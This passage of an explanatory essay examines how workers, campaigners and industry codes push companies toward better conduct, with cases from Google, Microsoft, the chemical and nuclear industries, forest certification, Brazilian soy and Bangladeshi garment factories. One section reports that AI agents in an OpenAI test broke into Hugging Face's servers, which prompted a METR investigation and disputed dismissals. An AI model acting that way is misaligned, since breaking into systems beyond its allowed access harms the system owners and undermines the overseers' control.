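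In the second test, a start-up advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers. Applicants who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44 per cent less than the $131 that other applicants bid. The true difference is probably smaller, because there were only 79 bids and leaving out the most extreme ones reduced the difference to about $30. The message also promised customers excellent service, which may have impressed some applicants more than the social aims did.

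Applicants may like a generous employer for selfish reasons. In the first test, the workers who asked for the least pay tended to be those who took the charitable giving as a sign that the employer would treat them well. A company could get that benefit by giving to charity while still harming strangers. However, in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, Burbano (2019) found that a similar message made gig workers more willing to do extra work, and that those most inclined to help others responded most.

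*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,206 job-seekers on Catho, a Brazilian job site. They rated invented adverts in which the researchers had randomly varied the pay, the benefits and the signs of good ESG conduct. The job-seekers knew the adverts were invented, but they had a reason to answer honestly because Catho would use their ratings to match them with real vacancies. On average, they valued a sign of good ESG conduct as much as a 10 per cent rise in pay. Rauter, one of the researchers, adds in a summary, *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?* (2025), that such a sign attracted about 60 per cent as much interest as the option to work from home.

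That average covers a wide gap between skilled workers, who valued good ESG conduct at about 16 per cent of their pay, and unskilled workers, who valued it at little more than 1 per cent. On these figures, recruits' disapproval is a much greater risk for a software company than for one that mainly hires unskilled labour. The preference was strongest among white and politically liberal job-seekers. In a companion article, *ESG Is the Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2025) found that ESG divided job-seekers more than any other benefit they tested. Of 1,067 Brazilian businesses that the researchers surveyed, 27 per cent named attracting and keeping staff as a primary benefit of ESG practices, compared with 53 per cent for reputation and brand value.

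People rating a job advert give up no pay, so wages in real jobs are a useful check. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, used records covering Sweden's private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people how environmentally sustainable 95 sectors seemed, then compared men in the same occupation, adjusting for differences such as schooling, place of residence and army enlistment test scores. Men in the fifth of sectors rated greenest earned about 8 per cent less than men in the other sectors. The gap was about 5 per cent for men who had worked in both kinds of sector and nearly 10 per cent for those who had stayed in one.

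Shorter hours did not explain the lower pay in greener sectors, and neither did better prospects, since pay there never fully caught up. The researchers also found that workers earned about 1.5 per cent more in years when their company received bad ESG news. Companies could be paying more to keep staff after their reputation is damaged, but the increase could also include bonuses for the extra work that a scandal creates.

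The Swedish and Brazilian studies differ on who gives up pay. In Sweden the gap was about 16 per cent near the bottom of the wage distribution and only 3 per cent near the top. The 2021 version of *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, by Krüger, Metzger and Wu, had reported a larger gap for highly skilled workers, which is closer to the Brazilian result. The lowest-paid Swedes seem unlikely to have the strongest environmental convictions. Some may have taken a job in recycling because no other was available, so the 8 per cent gap is probably not due to principle alone.

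### Higher pay for work that seems wrong

Schneider, Brun and Weber asked people in Switzerland how immoral they thought various industries were, then compared the answers with wages. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7 to 15 per cent more per hour, after adjustments for differences such as age, experience and managerial duties. For a company with a wage bill of $500 million, that would add $37 million to $74 million a year, even if everything the company did was legal. But the industries that people considered immoral included lending, which may pay well for other reasons. The premium also applies to a whole industry, so one tobacco company might save little by behaving better than its rivals.

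To rule out other differences between jobs, the researchers created small labour markets in a laboratory. The 240 participants competed for work advising a stranger on which of ten options to choose. In some markets the job was to recommend a good option. In others it was to recommend the only bad option and describe it as the best. The bad option paid the stranger nothing and reduced a donation to UNICEF by the cost of treating one child for malaria. The dishonest job paid nearly twice as much as the honest one, a difference of about 2.6 Swiss francs per round.

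The researchers had already used a separate game to see who would lie for money. Participants who had not lied offered to do the dishonest job in 62 per cent of rounds, compared with 91 per cent for those who had. Some of the dishonest jobs went unfilled, so the refusals prevented some harm.

A second experiment offered participants a job that moved donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. The number of jobs was fixed and somebody would always do the work, but those who took the job could reduce the harm at a small personal sacrifice. A person who cared only about results should therefore have wanted it, yet the more scrupulous participants still tended to stay away. Outside the laboratory, an employer can often find a willing colleague, a contractor or, increasingly, an AI agent to do what someone else has refused, in which case refusing keeps that person from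 taking part but doesn't prevent the harm.

People who took the harmful jobs sometimes chose to reduce the harm, and they did so more often than people in a comparable beneficial job chose to increase the benefit. Schneider and colleagues had not expected this and could not fully explain it.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's employees won the best-known victory of this kind over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google's work on the programme was legal. After the work became widely known inside the company in early 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and a week later it published AI principles that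 included a pledge not to build weapons.

The employees were in a strong position because AI specialists were scarce and Google's rivals were eager to hire them. Google also had little revenue to lose. Internal emails published by The Intercept suggested the work might eventually bring in $250 million a year, about 0.2 per cent of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. The protest also received a lot of press coverage, so Google may have been worried about its public image as well as its staff.

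The protest changed what Google did, but Project Maven continued without the company. Palantir, a data analysis company, became one of the project's main contractors and in 2024 won a Pentagon contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System.

Google's staff later lost much of their influence. In January 2023 Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts, and other technology companies were also cutting staff, so resigning became riskier. The best AI researchers could still find work easily, but they were a small part of the workforce. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count, over protests against Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government.

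On 4 February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Two senior executives wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. Other AI companies had also begun to take military work, so the weaker job market was probably not the only reason. No law or contract had required Google to keep the pledge.

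### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft employees began campaigning against the company's work for the Israeli military in 2024, and Microsoft dismissed several of them after protests. In May 2025 the company said its reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

On 6 August The Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft commissioned an outside review within days. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report and announced that the company had cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services. Microsoft relied on its own terms of service, which forbid the mass surveillance of civilians, and was not under a court order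 to act.

The timing suggests that the reporting was the immediate cause. Well over a year of protest had not stopped the service, but Microsoft acted seven weeks after the story appeared. The story gave Microsoft specific information about one customer, whereas the protesters mostly wanted the company to end all its work for the military, which it did not do.

Employees also contributed to the Guardian's story, which drew on leaked Microsoft documents and people from the company. The protests may also have made the report harder to ignore, especially as they intensified in August, when demonstrators occupied Smith's office. Nobody can say whether the article alone would have been enough. The Guardian later reported that the unit had quickly moved its data elsewhere, so the surveillance may have continued.

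### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

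OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust". According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not explain what the researchers had done.

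The researchers gave their account in public posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

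Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer, and a company can enforce a valid rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared, and OpenAI has not told them. The researchers also fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, because colleagues who don't know the details may decide that talking to an outside investigator is too risky.

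Confidentiality terms can also silence people who have already left. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox revealed this, the company dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements.

### What whistleblower laws leave out

Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid some dismissals, but they usually protect only people who report illegal conduct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, covers reports of fraud against shareholders, and the European Union's whistleblower directive covers breaches of EU law. An employee who reveals a harmful but legal practice may therefore have no protection. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made this complaint in an open letter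 in June 2024, pointing out that many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

British law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a danger to someone's health or safety, or damage to the environment, even if no one has broken the law. It sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling an employer or a regulator.

California has had a narrower exception for AI since January 2026. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects certain safety staff at developers of the most advanced models if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They do not have to show that the company has broken the law. But the Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so it does not cover most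 lawful harm. It also protects only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem, and not reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

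## Industry codes from Responsible Care to forest certification

A company's rivals may also want it to behave better, because its disasters can cost them money. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that shares in other chemical companies fell too, although those companies had no part in the accident. Investors had reason to expect stricter rules for every chemical plant.

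In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox cite industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. A careful company could do little about this by itself, because outsiders could not easily check its claims.

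Companies in an industry therefore share a reputation, which all of them depend on and any of them can damage. This gives them a reason to try self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and applies them to its own members. They may also hope to persuade legislators that no new law is necessary.

But each member can still gain by shirking. Suppose an industry has 50 companies of equal size, and a safety programme costs each of them $10 million a year. Each programme reduces the industry's expected losses from a scandal by $40 million, spread evenly. If all 50 companies adopt it, each spends $10 million and avoids $40 million in losses. But a company recovers only $800,000 from its own programme, so it would gain a net $9.2 million by quietly dropping it while the others carried on. A company that bore 30 per cent of the industry's losses would recover $12 million, so it might pay for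 a programme even if nobody else did.

To make the smaller companies comply, the industry has to catch and penalise those that don't. If inspectors catch one shirker in four, the penalty must exceed $36.8 million to outweigh the saving from shirking. Trade associations can rarely impose a penalty that large, because members can resign and, as Lenox points out, competition law restricts fines and collective boycotts. A code without penalties may even attract companies with poor records, since they have the most to gain from looking like everyone else.

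### Responsible Care

In October 1989 the main American chemical trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care and required all its members to follow it. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but by no set amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of King and Lenox's study it had never expelled a member for falling short.

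King and Lenox tested the code using Toxics Release Inventory data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and compared the prediction with its actual emissions. Members tended to be dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly than non-members afterwards.

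The second finding is weaker than the first. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully. King and Lenox are more confident that the code did not speed up members' improvement than that the code slowed it down.

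Companies choose whether to join, which makes a code's effect on pollution hard to measure. If the companies that find pollution hardest to reduce are the most eager to join, the code will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They needed a factor that would make a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying, and one candidate was the situation of the company's other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make membership more attractive to Dow but would not by itself reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

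With this correction, toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9 per cent higher at members' plants than at comparable plants of non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership cancelled out roughly four years of progress. The figure depends heavily on the method. The earlier draft found no average effect in most of its tests, and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution per employee in a few. The results would also be misleading if cleaning up one plant made it cheaper to clean up the company's others. Neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

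The code seems to have done more for safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran write that accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year. In the published version, from the same year, they estimated that membership reduced accidents at a plant by about two-thirds. A company has a selfish reason to adopt good safety advice, because an explosion damages its own factory and injures its own workers. It has much less reason to reduce routine emissions that harm only the neighbours.

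Responsible Care may also have protected the chemical industry's reputation without making the industry cleaner. Barnett and King (2008) found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company hurt other companies' share prices less after the code began.

In response, the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) that its members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45 per cent and nitrogen oxide emissions by 19 per cent since 2017. Emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2 per cent, but the number of facilities reporting them rose by 14 per cent. These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the improvement would have happened without the code.

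The council can also fairly say that the critical studies describe an older programme. The council began to require outside certification after 2002, and nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo third-party audits. But the company hires the auditors, and they mainly check that it has the right management systems, so a plant with excellent procedures for setting targets could pass even if its targets are easy.

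### Nuclear operators and their institute

American nuclear utilities had faced a similar problem ten years earlier. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the owners of every other reactor realised that another accident could end their business. By the end of that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it.

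The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sets standards for running nuclear plants and sends a team to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who can recognize a badly run control room. INPO grades each plant from 1 to 5. At a private annual meeting, it tells the industry's chief executives how the plants compare. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face peers whose companies it endangers. Those peers understand the grades much better than the public would, and they have a strong interest in seeing the worst plants improve.

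Bad grades also cost utilities money, because the insurer they jointly own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer requires INPO membership, and federal rules require plants to carry property insurance, so a utility that left INPO to avoid criticism would have trouble staying in business.

Peer pressure did not always work without the government. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board, and the utility's top executives left. Joseph Rees, whose *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment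 of a plant, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case.

Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and because every operator joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members. INPO also had the unusual advantages of having few members to watch, most of them local monopolies that could pass the cost of safety on to their customers.

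### Forest certification

Chemical and nuclear companies wrote their own rules, but the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, gave the timber industry's critics a share in writing its rules. Governments had failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the Rio summit the year before, so environmental groups, timber traders and others created a label for wood from well-managed forests. The council's members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers that each hold a third of the votes, which prevents timber companies from setting the standard alone. Independent certifiers inspect the forests, and a company that doesn't fix serious problems loses its certificate.

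Losing a certification label hurts a company only if its buyers care about the label. In 1997 the Rainforest Action Network, an American campaign group, began protesting at stores owned by Home Depot, the world's largest lumber retailer. In August 1999 the company promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and to favor certified wood. Other large retailers soon made similar promises. Targeting retailers avoided the weakness of consumer boycotts because campaigners had to persuade only a few purchasing departments instead of millions of shoppers.

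The timber industry responded with its own labels. The American Forest & Paper Association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the mid-1990s, and European forest owners set up what became the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) in 1999. The American scheme at first let companies verify their own compliance. It later added outside audits and an independent board, partly to compete with the FSC for retailers' approval. The PEFC now recognises the American scheme and certifies a much larger area of forest than the FSC. When a retailer accepts either label, a company that finds the FSC too strict can switch to the PEFC.

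Certification's effect on deforestation has been small or inconsistent. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, compared certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones before and after certification, and found no effect distinguishable from zero. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) found that FSC certification reduced deforestation in Indonesian Borneo by about 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Heilmayr and Lambin (2016) compared several schemes in Chile and found that the ones that environmental groups had helped to design did better than the industry's own.

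Deforestation may be the wrong test of forest certification in Mexico. Communities run many of the country's certified forests and already needed government approval to log them, so there was probably little illegal clearing for certification to prevent. A forest can also lose most of its animals while its trees still look healthy in satellite images.

Zwerts and colleagues (2024) set up camera traps at 474 places in 14 logging concessions, seven of them FSC-certified, in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions as in the others, and mammals heavier than 100 kilograms, such as forest elephants, 2.7 times as often. Certified companies have to control hunting, for example by closing old logging roads and checking vehicles for poached meat. The study has no data from before certification, so some of the certified forests may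 have had more wildlife to begin with. But the anti-poaching measures are a plausible cause, because the difference was greatest for large animals, which hunters most want.

### The Amazon soy moratorium

Soy traders in Brazil adopted a much simpler rule. In 2006 a Greenpeace campaign brought European companies close to boycotting soy from the Amazon. The traders that bought about 90 per cent of the region's crop responded with a moratorium whose final terms ruled out buying or financing soy from land cleared after July 2008. Brazilian law lets Amazon landowners clear up to 20 per cent of their property, so the traders refused some soy that farmers had grown legally.

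A working group of traders and campaigners used satellite images to check individual properties. In the 2022/23 season it blocked about 2,000 of them, or 5 per cent, according to *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon at risk* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026). Blocked farmers could still sell to smaller traders, but usually at a lower price. The traders' association, ABIOVE, calculated that 97 per cent of the deforestation on blocked properties was unauthorised. The moratorium therefore mostly punished illegal clearing that the government had failed to stop.

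Before the moratorium, about 30 per cent of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest. Rajão and colleagues put the figure at 4 per cent for the 6 million hectares of soy that farmers added by 2024. Farmers planted much of the new soy on old pasture and other land cleared before the cut-off date. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) report in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* that the agreement reduced deforestation in areas at risk from soy by 35 per cent during its first ten years, saving 1.8 million hectares of forest.

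That estimate comes from an earlier study whose comparison included the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, where the moratorium did not apply. If the moratorium pushed some clearing into the Cerrado, as Rausch and colleagues accept it may have, the comparison would exaggerate the moratorium's effect. The Brazilian government was also enforcing its forest laws more strictly for much of the decade. The Swiss branch of WWF, an environmental group that had helped to run the moratorium, funded the 2026 study. Even so, soy replaced very little forest during Jair Bolsonaro's presidency from 2019 to 2022, when the government relaxed enforcement. This suggests that the moratorium had an effect of its own.

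Farmers' groups had long objected that the traders were stricter than the law. In late 2024 Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, passed a law withdrawing tax breaks from companies that set stricter rules than the law required, but the Supreme Court suspended it during a legal challenge. CADE, the national competition authority, was also investigating whether the traders had formed a cartel. In September 2025 CADE decided to suspend the moratorium from 1 January 2026, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Amazon Soy Moratorium*. The competition case was then put on hold while the Supreme Court considered the tax laws.

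The threat to their tax breaks was enough to make most of the big traders end their commitments early in 2026. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Mato Grosso's law took effect on 1 January. According to Greenpeace, ABIOVE announced on 5 January that it planned to withdraw.

On 12 August the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional but also upheld the state laws (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*). It reasoned that companies are free to make such agreements, but states do not have to give them tax benefits (Macia, 2026, *STF valida moratória da soja*). The court also ended all the cases about the moratorium, including CADE's (O Tempo, 2026, *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça*). Traders can therefore revive the agreement without facing those cartel claims,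 but they would lose money. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense.

Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in areas under the moratorium and in nearby areas outside it. This is evidence against both the cartel allegation and the claim that the agreement had impoverished farmers in general. They predict that the end of the moratorium will lead to about 1.4 million (±0.67 million) hectares of extra deforestation over ten years. It is too early to check that forecast against satellite data.

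### Which designs change conduct

| Scheme | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Chemical companies | At first the companies themselves, later outside auditors | Advice and peer pressure; expulsion possible in theory |
| INPO | Nuclear utilities | INPO staff and experts from other utilities | Bad grades, higher insurance costs, possible referral to the regulator |
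| FSC | Environmental, social and business members | Independent certifiers whom the forest company pays | Loss of the certificate |
| Soy moratorium | Traders and campaign groups | A joint working group using satellite images | Loss of access to most large buyers |

INPO and the soy moratorium have the strongest records, although the evidence for INPO is mostly circumstantial. In both, a violator could lose something it could not easily replace. A utility needed its insurance and the regulator's permission to operate, and a farmer needed the large traders to buy the crop. A company that violated Responsible Care could lose only its membership of a trade association. The FSC falls in between, because its certificate's value depends on whether buyers insist on it or accept a rival label.

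Independent inspectors make it harder to hide a violation, but the results from Mexico suggest that they are not enough. What they inspect also matters. Anyone with a satellite image can check whether a field was forest in 2008, but an auditor who reviews a company's procedures may learn little about its emissions. Four schemes in such different industries are too few to show how much each feature contributes.

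The two strongest schemes also depended on government action. The NRC gave INPO's criticism force, while Mato Grosso made it expensive for traders to do more than the law required. In Bangladesh, clothing brands and unions tried to make a safety scheme enforceable by writing it into a contract.

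## Apparel supply chains from the Nike campaign to Rana Plaza

The Bangladeshi contract followed two decades of campaigns about factories that clothing and footwear brands did not own. Most brands design and market their products and pay other companies to make them. Nike bought its first shoes from Japanese factories in the 1960s, moved to South Korea and Taiwan as Japanese wages rose, and began buying from Indonesia in 1988. According to a 1988 State Department report cited by ProPublica, factory workers in Jakarta earned as little as $1 a day, compared with $8 in South Korea and $33 in Tokyo.

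The people who make the shoes work for a factory, so they are third parties to the brand. The factory sets their pay and conditions, but few shoppers have heard of it, so it has no reputation among them to lose. Campaigners therefore criticise the brand, which does have one, and count on it to threaten the factory with a loss of orders, much as forest campaigners used Home Depot to put pressure on timber companies.

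A brand can often afford better conditions. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004) reports that factory labour made up about 4 per cent of the cost of a $90 Nike shoe, so doubling wages would have added about $3.60 a pair. But the factory pays those wages, and a brand can demand improvements without offering a higher price. *Nike in Indonesia* describes how contractors undercut each other for big orders, which benefits buyers who know the contractors' costs. A contractor can also leave. In 2004 Dae Joo, which supplied Adidas and the backpack brand Jansport, confirmed that it was closing an Indonesian factory, and campaigners accused it of running away from the cost of decent conditions (The Independent, 2004).

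### Nike and the Indonesian minimum wage

In 1992 Cicih Sukaesih, who made Nike shoes for about the legal minimum of $1.26 a day, helped organise a two-day strike at her factory. The factory agreed to raise many workers' pay, then laid off Cicih and about two dozen others a few months later. The same year, the American labour organiser Jeff Ballinger wrote in *Harper's* magazine that one of her colleagues, who earned 14 cents an hour, would have needed more than 44,000 years to earn what Nike paid the basketball player Michael Jordan in a year.

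Nike introduced a code of conduct for its suppliers in 1992. In 1998 its co-founder, Phil Knight, promised cleaner factory air, more monitoring and a minimum age of 18 in shoe factories, but said nothing about raising wages. Indonesian workers have since told reporters that underage labour and forced overtime have ended, but that many need a second job to cover their living costs.

Harrison and Scorse used Indonesia's annual survey of manufacturers to find out whether the campaigns had raised pay. They had to separate the campaigns' effect from that of American groups' petitions to Washington to withdraw Indonesia's tariff privileges over its treatment of workers. The Indonesian government responded to the petitions mainly by doubling the minimum wage, adjusted for inflation. The minimum applied to every manufacturer, while campaigners concentrated on textiles, footwear and clothing, so any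 extra rise in pay in those industries could be due to the campaigns.

Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, give the average annual pay of production workers at exporting factories, in 1996 dollars:

| Exporting factories | 1990 | 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles, footwear and clothing | $623 | $886 | +$263 |
| Other industries | $824 | $905 | +$81 |

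Pay in the targeted industries rose by $182 more than in other industries, or 29 per cent of what their workers had earned in 1990. Among Indonesian-owned factories that did not export, pay rose slightly less in the targeted industries than in others, as one would expect if the pressure came through foreign buyers.

They also compared factories within the targeted industries. In districts where factories supplying Nike, Reebok or Adidas had attracted media attention, foreign-owned and exporting factories raised real wages by 20 to 25 per cent more than similar factories elsewhere. Skilled employees received no such increase, which makes a general boom in shoes and clothing a less likely explanation. The higher minimum wage accounted for a further rise of about 25 per cent across manufacturing, so unskilled workers at the targeted factories gained up to 50 per cent in all.

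The minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 per cent, while the campaigns caused no net job loss. Some factories in the targeted industries closed, but the rest hired enough people to replace the lost jobs. In the 2004 paper, textile, footwear and clothing exporters with at least 100 workers were about 2 percentage points more likely to close in a given year between 1990 and 1996. About 10 per cent of all factories closed in an average year.

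The closures are harder to interpret than the wage gains. The 2004 paper found no link between a factory's wage increases and its chance of closing. The final version, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), found the extra closures among smaller plants, along with lower profits and investment, but still no significant effect on employment. Nike's share of the world footwear market grew by almost half during the 1990s, which must have made it easier for its suppliers to raise pay and hire at the same time. A campaign against a shrinking industry with thin profit margins could lead to many more job losses.

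The campaigns raised pay mostly by getting factories to obey the law. Many Indonesian employers ignored the minimum wage, and the fine for doing so in the mid-1990s was about $50. A growing number of workers went on strike, mainly to demand that employers pay the minimum. Harrison and Scorse's 2004 paper attributes all the extra wage growth at the targeted exporters to better compliance. For each additional 1 per cent by which the minimum wage exceeded a factory's previous pay, the average factory raised pay by about 0.5 per cent, while the targeted exporters raised it by the full 1 per cent.

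The result is therefore good evidence that pressure on brands can substitute for labour inspectors, but weak evidence that it can restrain companies from doing harm that the law allows. Campaigners could point to the government's minimum wage, and anyone could check whether a factory paid it. They had no agreed figure for a fair wage above that minimum, and low pay is still the main complaint of Nike's Indonesian workers.

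### Why audits missed the danger at Rana Plaza

Codes like Nike's became the industry's normal way of policing its suppliers. A brand writes the rules, the factory agrees to them, and an auditor visits to check things like pay records, working hours and fire exits.

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building in Savar, near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,130 people. It housed five garment factories, although its permit was for commercial use, and its owner had altered it illegally. Sultan, Antara and Islam (2023), in *Ten Years After Rana Plaza*, write that the authorities had closed the building as unsafe the day before, but managers pushed workers to go in to finish urgent orders.

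Auditors had visited at least two of the five factories in Rana Plaza. They checked for breaches of labour standards and did not test whether the building could bear the weight of its machines and extra floors. Better auditors using the same checklist would probably have missed the danger.

Audits could also miss hazards that were on the checklist. In September 2012 more than 250 workers died in a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, Pakistan, weeks after the factory received an international certificate for good working conditions. Nike's Indonesian workers told ProPublica that factories know when auditors are coming, and that one factory had handed out safety equipment the day before a visit. Nike says some of its visits are unannounced. Auditors who want to keep their clients also have a reason not to inspect too closely.

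Even when an audit found a problem, the brand did not always act on it. In 2011, an auditor working for Walmart rated the Tazreen factory near Dhaka high-risk. Workers were still making Walmart clothes there in November 2012, when a fire killed at least 112 of them. Walmart said a supplier had subcontracted the work to Tazreen without permission.

Subcontracting put many factories beyond the reach of any audit. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) cites an estimate by two New York University researchers that 54 per cent of Bangladesh's garment factories were unregistered subcontractors. But nobody had a reliable list of factories. The Center for Global Workers' Rights calculated in its *CGWR Critique of Stern Report* (2021) that the university's database, which listed 7,165 export factories, overstated their number by at least 2,000,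 partly because it still included the five in Rana Plaza. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights acknowledged that its sources listed closed factories.

Government inspectors were no better at finding hazards. They announced their visits in advance and could take up to three years to return to a factory that had broken the rules.

### How the Bangladesh Accord worked

Within weeks of the collapse, brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies, most of them European, eventually joined. Unlike earlier codes, it included promises from brands to unions as well as demands on suppliers.

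1. **Commitment.** Each brand agreed for five years to make its Bangladeshi suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency.
2. **Inspection.** Engineers checked each factory's structure, wiring and fire safety. Sultan and colleagues put the number of factories inspected at more than 1,300.
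3. **Publication.** The Accord put the inspection reports and repair plans online, so workers, journalists and other buyers could see which repairs were late.
4. **Finance.** Brands had to agree terms with their suppliers that made the repairs affordable, for example by lending money or paying more for clothes.
5. **Arbitration.** Unions could take a brand that broke its promises to the steering committee and then to binding arbitration, and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award.
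6. **Loss of orders.** If a factory refused to make repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from it.

Under the Accord, a factory that ignored one buyer's complaint risked losing the orders of all the Accord brands at once, where previously it had risked only that buyer's orders. Responsible Care had lacked this kind of collective penalty.

In 2016 the unions used the arbitration clause to bring two cases in The Hague against brands they accused of failing to get their suppliers to make repairs on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories.

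Financing was the weakest part of the repair program. Bossavie and colleagues report that factories paid for most of the repairs while buyers kept pushing for lower prices. In 2017 the Accord set up a repair fund of $1.4 million, or little more than $1,000 for each factory it had inspected.

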